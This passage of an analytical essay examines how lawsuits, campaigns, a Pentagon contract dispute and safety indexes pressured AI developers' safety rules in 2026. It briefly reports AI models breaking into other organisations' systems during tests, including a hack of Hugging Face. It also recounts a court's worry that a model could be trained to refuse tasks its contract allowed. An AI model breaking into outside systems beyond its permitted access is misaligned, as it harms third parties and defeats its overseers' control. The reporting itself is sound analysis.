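The first demand disputes the validity of existing norms and tries to build a new one, a rule about who may approve a model. Uthmeier supported it with OpenAI's own disclosures, including one about the hacking of Hugging Face, and with Altman's calls for the industry to slow down. He argued that the company had asked the government to "tie them to the mast". He also quoted Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, who had accused both companies of gambling with people's lives.

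OpenAI had announced three days earlier that it was pausing training of its most capable models until it was confident of additional safeguards. The injunction request cannot have caused that pause, though the suit was already almost four months old. OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri cited the pause in response and said governments have an important role in setting safety standards.

The demand for outside approval fits Florida's law poorly, because that law protects consumers from unfair trade and a Floridian's subscription has little to do with the training of an unreleased model. The demand also covers "any" model, including small and harmless ones. The other five demands fit the law better because they concern what OpenAI offers and tells people in Florida. Even if a court required outside approval, somebody would have to supervise it, and the Idaho judge who spent thirteen years on one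 Medicaid tool had little faith that courts could do that kind of work well.

Uthmeier's use of Altman's words also creates a problem for regulators, who want companies to disclose accidents and speak honestly about risk. Executives who do this may later find their words quoted in a complaint. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, likewise announced a suit with a quotation from Altman, who had told Politico that the world should accept "some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits.

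### Eight more states

State attorneys general had sent several warnings before they sued. In August 2025, 44 of them wrote to twelve companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Replika, about chatbots that had sexual conversations with children. The Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Demands Companies End Predatory AI Interactions with Kids* (2025) cites internal Meta documents that allowed the company's assistants to flirt with children as young as eight. Attorneys general demanded stronger safeguards in a second letter in December (Iowa Attorney General, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Continues Fight to Protect Children*, 2025). After the Hugging Face hack, fifteen states demanded an explanation from OpenAI (Iowa Attorney General, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026).

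On 14 October 2026 Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. They allege that ChatGPT's agreeable manner wins users' trust and then reinforces delusions, gives dangerous medical advice and helps people plan violence. Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) notes that all but Arizona have Republican attorneys general and that 42 attorneys general joined similar litigation against Meta in 2023. The earlier letter had 44 signatories and only eight states sued, but that does not necessarily mean the others changed their minds, because signing a letter costs much less than running a lawsuit.

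The states want penalties and an end to misleading safety claims, and some want OpenAI to delete data it allegedly collected unlawfully from minors, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?*. They also ask courts to change how ChatGPT treats young users and to recover profits made from those it harmed. Another demand would bar OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values. Unlike data deletion, which an auditor can check, alignment with human values has no agreed test, so an order in those words would impose what Wiener calls a fundamental norm without a standard for following it.

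OpenAI had launched a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August, with stronger protections around suicide and sexual content. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) points out that all the alleged incidents may have happened before that launch. The states replied that the new version may be no less dangerous, and the watchdog group Common Sense Media had found a week earlier that some of its protections did not work as intended. A later improvement does not undo a past injury, but it weakens the case for ordering changes the company has already made.

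OpenAI described its protections for young people as industry-leading but admitted that no system is perfect. It said it had found nothing close to the July hack in its review of misaligned models. It also said it would work with states on policies for the whole industry, "not just one company". The complaint about being singled out is fair, since the August 2025 letter had named eleven other companies. But Kansas's attorney general, Kris Kobach, argued against waiting for a national rule, saying that Congress had more than 150 AI bills before it and most had not received a committee vote.

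A settlement with one company can lead to a rule for others. In August 2026 Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement over teenagers' use of social media and accepted stronger child-safety measures on Facebook and Instagram. A company that has to pay for a safeguard has good reason to want its rivals to do the same, and Fortune reported that Meta then quickly urged competitors to adopt similar measures.

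It is harder to tell from the complaints why the states sued. Kobach and Bird say they want to protect children, and that may be entirely true, but money and politics could matter too. A private law firm, Keller Postman, signed Florida's complaint alongside the state's lawyers, and Iowa's attorney general recommended hiring outside lawyers on a contingent fee, which normally pays them a share of what they recover. Lawyers paid this way gain more from damages than from a better age check, but this doesn't affect whether the allegations are true.

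In Canada, OpenAI changed a practice without a court order. In February 2026, regulators there called for changes after the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had flagged the account of the alleged shooter in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in 2025 but had not told the police. The company then agreed to new policies on working with Canadian law enforcement, according to Engadget's *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development*. Because the change closely matches the demand, the regulators' influence is easier to believe than it would be for a general safety update. The new policies may also harm some users, because a company that reports more users to the police will sometimes report people who were writing fiction or venting.

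### Which rules each legal theory can reach

*How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) describes the October suits as using consumer law to challenge the design of AI. Each legal theory applies to different parts of a developer's rules.

| Theory | Developer rules it can reach | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Product liability for a design defect | Age checks, reporting tools, human-like features | Does not cover ideas or expression |
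| Failure to warn | Warnings to users and parents | A company can add a warning and keep the design |
| Deceptive practices | Public claims about safety and testing | A company can withdraw the claim |
| Unfair or unconscionable practices | Terms of use, missing safeguards | The standard is vague |
| Children's data protection | Notice, parental consent, storage of chats | Does not govern the chatbot's advice |
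| Public nuisance | Potentially any conduct that endangers the public | Its breadth makes it hard to predict |

Most of these theories work best after somebody has been hurt and against a product that people can already use. They apply much better to usage policies and product features than to frontier safety frameworks, which concern disasters that have not happened and models that nobody outside the company has seen. This helps explain why Florida and the other states added self-improving models and rogue agents to cases mainly about children. A nonprofit that sued in November 2026 to halt development faces the same difficulty.

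Legislatures can fill some of the gaps in consumer protection law by passing statutes about design. Nebraska's suit against OpenAI relies partly on the state's Age-Appropriate Online Design Code Act, according to The Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'*. With that statute, the state doesn't have to argue that every missing safeguard misled customers.

### Grok's sexualised images

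The dispute over Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's AI company xAI, moved much faster. Grok also works inside the social network X. Around the end of 2025, users began posting photographs of women, and in some cases children, and telling Grok to put them in bikinis or remove their clothes. Grok posted many of the results as public replies. The people in the photographs had not consented, and leaving X would not have protected them.

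Women whose pictures had been altered complained publicly, and governments soon did too. Musk first put responsibility on users, saying that anyone who made illegal content with Grok would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it. The company then changed its rules twice within a week.

| Date in January 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 | X limits Grok's image generation on the network to paying subscribers |
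| 10–11 | Indonesia and then Malaysia block Grok |
| 12 | Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opens an investigation |
| 14 | California's attorney general announces an investigation; X says Grok will no longer edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing |
| 26 | The European Commission opens an investigation |

The first change restricted who could make the images, and the British government called it insulting to victims because it turned an abusive feature into a paid one. The second restricted what Grok would do for everyone on X, including subscribers. Both came before Ofcom or the Commission had found any breach of the law. Indonesia and Malaysia later restored access after receiving assurances about safeguards.

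It is impossible to separate the effects of the blocks, the investigations and the bad publicity, because they came within days of one another. But the challengers had an easier case to make than the families did. Garcia had to argue that months of conversation contributed to a death, while a woman whose photograph had been altered could simply show the image, which was itself the harm.

European regulators could also use data protection law regardless of a user's age. A photograph of an identifiable person is personal data, so a company needs a lawful basis for processing it, even if the person has never opened an account. Ireland's data protection regulator opened an inquiry into Grok on these grounds in February.

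The affair also hastened a British law against creating intimate images of adults without their consent. Parliament had passed it in 2025, but ministers did not bring it into force until February 2026. The offence applies to the person who makes the image, which supports Musk's view that users are responsible, while Ofcom's investigation concerned the duties of the company that gave them the tool.

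## Campaigns for stricter limits and a government's demand for looser ones

The lawsuits over ChatGPT and the outcry over Grok concerned products that people were already using. Other campaigners want to stop companies from building more powerful models. While they pressed for stricter limits in 2026, the US military demanded that Anthropic drop two of its existing limits.

### From open letters to a lawsuit

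In March 2023, days after OpenAI released GPT-4, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, the Future of Life Institute, published an open letter. It asked all AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. No major developer paused, and Musk founded xAI the same year.

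The letter proposed that laboratories and outside experts use the six-month pause to write shared safety protocols, and that governments impose a moratorium if the companies would not agree to pause. By the end of 2023 Anthropic and OpenAI had each published a safety framework, but the companies wrote these themselves and the pause had not happened. The order of events does not show that the letter prompted the frameworks.

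Later letters asked for more. The Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence (2025) calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and there is "strong public buy-in". The second condition would give the public a say in whether to build the technology at all, which no company's consultation has offered. In July 2026 another letter asked for controls on the pace of AI development, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78*. People across the United States protested against data centres that month.

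A few campaigners had gone on hunger strike in September 2025, including Guido Reichstadter outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco and Michaël Trazzi outside Google DeepMind's in London. Trazzi wanted DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, to say publicly that the company would stop releasing frontier models if the other leading developers did too. This was a modest demand, since DeepMind would have had to stop only if its rivals agreed to do the same. Neither company halted its work.

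On 12 November 2026, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXSI in San Francisco Superior Court, according to an Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News. The four nonprofits asked a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models. In the headline of *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026), Public Citizen alleges that the companies' systems proliferate bioweapons and cyberattacks.

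The suit relies on California's unfair competition law, which lets a plaintiff treat a breach of another law as an unlawful business practice. The nonprofits say the companies endanger public health and interfere with the use of property, such as other people's computers. These allegations correspond to the state's definition of a nuisance, which courts have long applied to problems like polluted water and blocked roads. A private plaintiff must also have lost money or property. The nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other planned work to deal with the dangers of AI, and California's supreme court has accepted this kind of loss from an organisation before.

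The campaigners have better evidence than they had in 2023. By late September, four of the five defendants had disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face, three break-ins by Claude that Anthropic found after reviewing 141,000 test runs, three by Google's Gemini and one by a Meta model. A court can deal with these incidents much more easily than with a prediction of human extinction.

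But the remedy goes far beyond those incidents. Several of the hacks happened during cybersecurity tests, and a judge could try to prevent more of them by ordering companies to isolate such tests from the internet. An order against any new model would also cover harmless ones, as would the injunction Florida requested. The plaintiffs argue that safer testing would not be enough because the companies are working towards systems that nobody could bring back under control. For this claim they rely heavily on the defendants' own words. For instance, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four.

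### An appeal to investors

Six days later, campaigners tried to damage the reputation of a single company, Anthropic. They published *The MisAnthropic Statement* on 18 November, the day before the company's shares began trading. The three-sentence statement accuses Anthropic of warning about AI that improves itself while racing to build it first, of using "safety branding" to court investors, employees and the public, and of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges" and lobbied for regulation in its own interest. It concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company".

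At least 80 people signed the petition at the start, according to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026). They disagree about a great deal. Nate Soares runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned for years that advanced AI could kill everyone, while Guillaume Verdon, known online as Beff Jezos, is a prominent advocate of developing AI as fast as possible. Some signatories also have a commercial interest. Igor Babuschkin, for example, co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company.

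The statement doesn't propose a replacement rule, and such a mixed group could hardly have agreed on one. Its signatories share a charge of hypocrisy. Someone who thinks AI should advance faster can object to Anthropic's lobbying, while someone who wants it stopped can object to the racing. This breadth makes the statement harder to dismiss as one faction's complaint, but Anthropic could not satisfy the signatories by changing any particular policy. Exame's *A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura* (2026) also points out that the statement accuses the company over its conduct and does not test its models.

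Max Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, urged people to think twice before risking "the lives of their loved ones" by investing. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* reports that the offering still raised a record $81.3 billion and valued the company at about $1.5 trillion.

This was a poor test of whether reputation matters, because demand for the shares had evidently outgrown the original price range before most investors could have read the statement. On the day the statement appeared, ABC Color's *Científicos y juristas advierten que Anthropic no es segura* (2026) relayed a report that Anthropic was considering a price of up to $85 a share, above the original range of $70 to $78.

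The accusation may not have alarmed investors anyway. In its filing for the share sale, Anthropic described a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps to build the next, and presented this as a possible competitive advantage. Tegmark cited the same claim as proof of recklessness, but investors who care only about returns could see it as a reason to buy.

### The promise to pause alone

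The statement's most specific charge concerns Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's counterpart to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. In the 2023 version, Anthropic committed not to train or release models above certain levels of risk without the safeguards the policy required for those levels. If the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would have to stop, even if its competitors carried on.

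In February 2026 Anthropic published the third version of its scaling policy. The company still assesses risk, but it dropped the commitment to pause alone, which had fixed in advance when it would have to stop, whatever its rivals were doing.

Anthropic's old rule did not depend on what other companies did, unlike the promise Trazzi wanted from DeepMind. It would have mattered most when it was hardest to keep, with safeguards late and competitors moving ahead. That is the main reason both for a company to want to drop it and for outsiders to have valued it.

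Amodei explained his thinking a few weeks before the statement, in a long public reply to Nathan Calvin, an AI safety campaigner. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, reproduces the exchange. Calvin had listed nine things that made him doubt what kind of company Anthropic is. They included the new scaling policy, deals for $500 billion of computing power, a second framework that places no binding limits on how the company uses its models internally, and a draft bill that would override parts of state law.

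According to Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei defended the two policy changes as necessary for flexibility, described the computing deals and similar items as ordinary business, and conceded that Anthropic could have handled some of the rest better. This defence draws on an older argument that Amodei calls the "race to the top". He argues that by building AI responsibly, Anthropic shows that it can be done and raises the standard for everyone else, and that its example has much more influence if its models are among the best. On this view, a company that pauses alone loses the influence that made its good behaviour worthwhile.

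The argument has some force, because a developer that stops does not stop the others. It is also very convenient for Anthropic, since it turns commercial success into a condition of safety and could justify giving up almost any costly rule. To meet that suspicion, Amodei listed safety measures that had cost the company money:

- Anthropic had its first models of the powerful Mythos class in February 2026 but did not release them generally until June, when it had stronger protections against cyberattacks.
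- Its filters against biological weapons also block legitimate questions, and competitors use this to win over biologists.
- It refuses to sell to companies under Chinese control, including those operating through third countries.
- It supported SB 53, a Californian AI safety law, when regulation was unpopular, and says it argued for a stronger version than the one that passed.

The last item seems to conflict with a claim by the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), the nonprofit that publicised the statement. According to Mint, CAIS alleges that Anthropic tried to weaken AI bills in California and New York. The two claims could both be true if they concern different bills or different parts of the same bill.

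The list is good evidence that Anthropic sometimes accepts losses for the sake of safety, but it does not quite answer the complaint about the scaling policy. In each case, Anthropic showed restraint after judging that restraint was right. A binding commitment is meant to restrain the company when pressure from rivals and investors sways its judgement the other way. The list will reassure people who trust Amodei's judgement, but not those who wanted a binding rule because they did not trust anybody's judgement.

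The critics disagree about what was lost. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* called the pledge "a core safety commitment". The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, argues that a company cannot convincingly present itself as safe while weakening its earlier commitments. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, thinks the policy was always inadequate. She says in the AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector* that it focused on future catastrophes and neglected the harm today's chatbots cause through ordinary errors. She describes the company as dropping a "veneer of safety"; if she is right, restoring the old text would achieve little.

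Anthropic removed its promise to pause rather than openly breaking it, so going ahead without adequate safeguards would no longer breach its own policy. Outsiders condemned the removal, which by Deitelhoff and Zimmermann's test suggests that the norm of keeping safety promises has survived better than the promise itself. But the condemnation carried no penalty, and Anthropic has not restored the promise.

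### Six weeks

On 30 November 2026, in the second part of his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (how well a model follows human values and intentions). He said the company wanted to hold itself to "a higher standard of safety". Anthropic was also holding back general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making AI more capable.

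The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the six-week training delay and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The postponement is shorter than the delay because smaller-scale research at Anthropic continues in the meantime and other developers do not have to wait. The estimate depends on the group's model of how AI progresses. It measures only the postponement, not any benefit from Anthropic's engineers fixing serious security weaknesses during those six weeks.

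These measures give the campaigners some of what they wanted, but they don't restore the 2023 policy's requirement that Anthropic stop if safeguards were missing. Amodei now decides whether to wait and for how long. In the essay he still called a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", adding that if Anthropic ever stopped believing that AI could be built safely, "we would stop". He stated this as an intention and gave no test that an outsider could apply.

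No available evidence shows that the nonprofits' suit or the MisAnthropic Statement caused the delay, although Anthropic announced it 18 days after the suit and 12 days after the statement. Amodei said no incident had prompted it, and there are several other possible causes. Amodei, Sam Altman and Mark Zuckerberg had already called for slower development in September, days after Jacob Coxon made accusations against OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI had paused its own largest training runs. Anthropic had also just raised $81 billion, so it could probably afford a six-week delay more easily than it could have a year earlier.

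To tell these explanations apart, a researcher would need to know when Anthropic began planning the delay and what its executives said to one another at the time. If the plan dated from October, for example, neither the suit nor the statement could have caused it.

### The Pentagon's demand

Researchers do have such records for the dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The two sides' emails and draft contract terms became evidence in a lawsuit. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the facts, most of which neither side disputes.

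American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon used special versions called Claude Gov. The usage policy for this work was looser than the public one. It allowed uses such as the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, meaning the use of weapons that kill without a human decision. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not technically enforce them on the Pentagon's systems or see what the military asked Claude to do.

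For some time, the Pentagon did not object to Anthropic's usage restrictions. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. In the autumn it told Anthropic to remove them all and let the military use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

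Amodei gave the Pentagon two reasons. He did not think Claude was reliable enough to choose targets when a mistake could be so grave. He also argued that a promise to follow existing law would not rule out mass surveillance, because AI makes it possible to assemble information about Americans on a scale that lawmakers did not foresee. He offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

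The government's strongest argument was that an elected government answers to voters and courts for how it fights, while a software company does not, and that a commander can't have a supplier deciding mid-operation which lawful orders its product will support. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, said Anthropic had proposed at a December meeting that the military telephone the company for permission if it needed an exception. If Michael's account is accurate, this was a bad proposal, because it would have involved the company in individual operations. Amodei later said publicly that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions.

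In Wiener's terms, the Pentagon was objecting to one norm and building another. It rejected the idea that a supplier may set limits stricter than the law and put forward its own rule, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered in January 2026 for every AI contract. The two sides exchanged drafts for three months. Few of the critics described so far have had such access, which the Pentagon used to ask for weaker restrictions.

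On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, the Pentagon would declare the company a supply-chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. The threats contradict each other, because the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it. On 26 February Amodei said the company "cannot in good conscience" agree.

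President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology at 3:47 p.m. on the 27th, before the deadline had passed. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic, which would have covered even work unrelated to defence. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours, according to Texas Public Radio's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). That deal set off the fastest growth of the QuitGPT boycott.

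More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic in fear or confusion, and the company estimated that the full measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. On 4 March, after the designation had been signed, Michael still emailed Amodei a new draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Two courts and two designations

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had used two laws. Each law gives the government a separate power to exclude a supplier, as Anthropic (2026) explained in a brief. The cases have so far had opposite results.

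In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had denied it notice and a hearing. The law in that case defines a supply-chain risk as the danger that an adversary may sabotage or subvert a national security system. Lin found no reasonable basis to think Anthropic would do so. The government's whole justification was a four-page memo by Michael. Much of it was based on the false claim that Anthropic could access Claude after delivery, which the government eventually stopped relying on.

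National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026) reports that Lin cancelled the designation, made her earlier injunction permanent and refused the government even a short delay. She wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier, and she did not rule that Anthropic's limits were wise or that the Pentagon had to accept them.

The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. heard the challenge to the second designation, made under a 2018 law on supply-chain security. In April it refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed limited financial harm to one company against having judges manage the military's supply of AI during an active conflict. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one.

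Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the contract allowed. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had "no reason to doubt" the company's noble intentions but thought them irrelevant, because this law depends on what a supplier does, not why. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" is not a supply-chain risk under the law, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

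| | California district court | D.C. appeals court |
|---|---|---|
| What makes a supplier a risk | Possible sabotage or subversion by an adversary | Possible manipulation of the product, whatever the motive |
| Was the designation retaliation for speech? | Yes | No |
| Effect of the ruling | The designation and the wider bans are void | The Pentagon may remove Claude and bar contractors from using it in their work for the department |

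The disagreement is partly about how AI models work. Lin stressed that a delivered model cannot change by itself, that Anthropic cannot alter it or switch it off, and that the Pentagon tests each new version before use. The majority in Washington was concerned with how the company trains the model before delivery. Tests might not reveal a restriction built in during training, and the government's lawyers told Lin that the models are too vast and opaque to inspect like hardware.

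That concern is reasonable, but it would apply to any developer. The government conceded in Lin's court that Claude was no riskier than other models of its kind. Anthropic differed mainly in having openly refused some uses, and a supplier that meant to sabotage the military would presumably have signed the contract and said nothing.

The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the September ruling "completely validates the Department's position". Anthropic said it disagreed and pointed out that another court had found the parallel designation unlawful. On 13 October it asked the same three judges or the full court to rehear the case. Anthropic argued that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that could reach any government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

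On 18 November the government asked the full court not to rehear the case, saying that it raises no legal question of wide importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The designation remains in effect in the meantime.

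### What each kind of leverage achieved

The challengers in these cases relied on different kinds of pressure, and the results so far are uneven.

| Challenger | Leverage | Demand | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter | Reputation | Six months without training more powerful models | No major developer paused |
| Hunger strikers | Moral pressure and publicity | A halt, or a promise to halt if others do | No halt |
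| Four nonprofits | Litigation | No new models from five companies | Case pending |
| MisAnthropic Statement | Reputation with investors | Reject Anthropic's attempt to gain power | Record share sale the next day |
| Pentagon | Purchasing power, then state authority | All lawful uses of Claude | Anthropic dropped most restrictions on military use and kept two |

The clearest rule change in the table made the rules looser. Anthropic removed most of its remaining restrictions on military use after the Pentagon demanded that it remove all of them, which is undisputed in the court record. Even in this case, the Pentagon's influence doesn't fully explain the change. Anthropic had been adapting its terms for government customers for some time, and it may not have minded losing the restrictions it gave up.

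The Pentagon's purchasing power was not enough to make Anthropic give up the last two limits, because the company could survive without an agreement worth up to $200 million. The Pentagon then declared Anthropic a risk, a step no ordinary customer could take. This threatened Anthropic's business with every defence contractor, which was worth far more than the Pentagon's own purchases. Anthropic still refused, and courts have so far stopped the broadest measures. The government also wanted Anthropic's products. In April 2026, during the litigation, officials were discussing how to use the company's new Mythos model, and news reports said that the National Security Agency had begun to deploy it.

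A buyer that objects to a supplier's rule can switch suppliers instead of getting the rule changed. Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI's deal gave the Pentagon an alternative. Anthropic's policy kept its limits, but the military work they governed could move to a competitor with different terms. For people worried about AI surveillance, the terms of the replacement contract may matter more than Anthropic's refusal. Campaigners for a pause face the same difficulty, because if one company holds back, its rivals can still continue.

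Each of these is a single case, which can disprove a general claim more easily than it can establish one. The Pentagon dispute refutes the idea that developers always abandon a safety rule when a powerful government insists. It doesn't show how often developers refuse, or whether Anthropic would refuse again now that it has public shareholders. The failure of the pause letter also doesn't prove that reputation never works, since a smaller request with the same signatures might have succeeded.

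Different kinds of leverage are also hard to compare here because the challengers wanted different things. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to delete some clauses from a contract, while the nonprofits want five companies to give up their main line of business. If the Pentagon got further, the reason may be its power or its smaller request. A fairer comparison would need a weak and a strong challenger making the same demand of the same company, which did not happen in these cases.

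Anthropic's two remaining limits protect Americans whose data an AI might collect and people abroad whom an autonomous weapon might target, but these people had no part in the negotiations between the company and the Pentagon. The American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Democracy & Technology could present arguments to the court in Washington only after the dispute had become a lawsuit. If Anthropic and the Pentagon had agreed on the draft of 4 March, there might never have been a public record of what either side gave up.

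## Outside scoring of developers against their own promises

When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally, critics could compare the old text with the new one. Most promises are harder to check because they are loosely worded and the relevant facts are inside the company. Some academics and nonprofits have tried to check them by breaking a commitment into indicators (narrow questions that evidence can answer), gathering the evidence and grading the company on it. Some also ask the company for its side.

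### Sixteen companies and the White House

In 2023 the Biden administration obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple signed on in July 2024. The commitments filled three pages and included no way to monitor compliance. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* scored all 16 companies on what they had published about themselves by the end of 2024.

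The researchers split the commitments into 30 indicators. A company earned one point if its documents satisfied an indicator and nothing if they did not. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on about 76% of them and settled the rest with their co-authors. OpenAI came first:

| Commitment | Indicators | OpenAI's points |
|---|---|---|
| Testing models by attacking them | 3 | 3 |
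| Sharing information on risks | 4 | 4 |
| Protecting model weights from theft | 3 | 2 |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 2 |
| Marking AI-made audio and images | 4 | 4 |
| Public reporting | 7 | 5 |
| Research on risks to society | 4 | 3 |
| Helping with society's greatest challenges | 3 | 2 |
| **Total** | **30** | **25 (83%)** |

OpenAI lost points partly because the researchers found no public evidence of a programme to detect insider threats, or of a trust and safety team with enough resources or authority. The average across all companies was 53%, and Apple came last with 13%, or four points.

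Small choices had large effects on these scores. The commitment on marking content covers audio and images, and the researchers gave all four points for it to companies that make neither. Such a company got as many points from this commitment alone as Apple got in total. The paper also gives two averages for protecting model weights, 17% and 23%. They differ because Palantir gets all three points in the table of scores but is listed in the text among the companies with zero. Palantir's total is 47% with those points and 37% without them.

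The researchers also decided to credit constructive steps even when a company's other conduct contradicted them, so a point did not mean that the company had solved the problem. Meta earned one for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, although the researchers noted that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

The scores are now mostly out of date, because they describe the flagship models of 2024 and laws such as California's SB 53 have since made some disclosures compulsory. The researchers' advice remains more relevant. They wanted commitments precise enough to test, suited to each company's business, and backed by evidence the public could verify.

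### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, grades AI companies about twice a year. Its latest *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, covers nine companies, using 37 indicators in six domains. The institute's staff collected evidence until 3 June from company documents, safety benchmarks, news reports and a survey of the companies. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the domains they knew best.

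| Company | Overall grade | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B- | D+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | D+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | D | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C- | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D- | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | F | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F | D- |
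| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | D- |

"Existential safety" refers to how well a company has prepared to control systems at least as capable as people. The other three domains are risk assessment, current harms, and governance and accountability.

The institute averaged the experts' grades within each domain and then averaged the six domains, using the US scale, where an A is 4 and an F is 0. Anthropic's domain grades were C+, B-, B-, D+, B and B+, which convert to 2.3, 2.7, 2.7, 1.3, 3.0 and 3.3 and average 2.55. Its published score was 2.66, just below the 2.7 needed for a B-. The published score is slightly higher than 2.55 presumably because the institute averaged the exact domain scores before converting them to letters.

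OpenAI got a C+ in the previous edition and fell 0.02 short of another. That difference is too small to show a decline, especially because the institute had added indicators on military use and serious incidents between editions. The experts' individual grades are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how much they disagreed. The gap between Anthropic and Mistral is far too wide to dismiss in the same way.

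Unlike the White House study, the index mainly measures companies against the experts' own idea of adequate safety, so a company that promises little can keep its word and still fail. Mistral told AFP that the framework does not suit its approach, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral releases models that anyone can download and modify, which limits what it can control afterwards. But it did not publish a safety framework or answer the institute's survey, though it could have done either.

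Two of the ten indicators for information sharing are harder to defend. One is whether a company answered the institute's own survey, and the other is whether it endorsed the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, which the institute organised. A developer could have excellent safeguards and still oppose a ban on superintelligence. The experts could weight the indicators as they liked, so it is impossible to tell how much these two lowered any company's score.

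The three leading companies all got their best grades for sharing information and their worst for existential safety. Openness is valuable, but it can make a company look safer than it is. The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' reports and has to assume they are truthful. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns against treating the grades as certificates of how safely a model performs.

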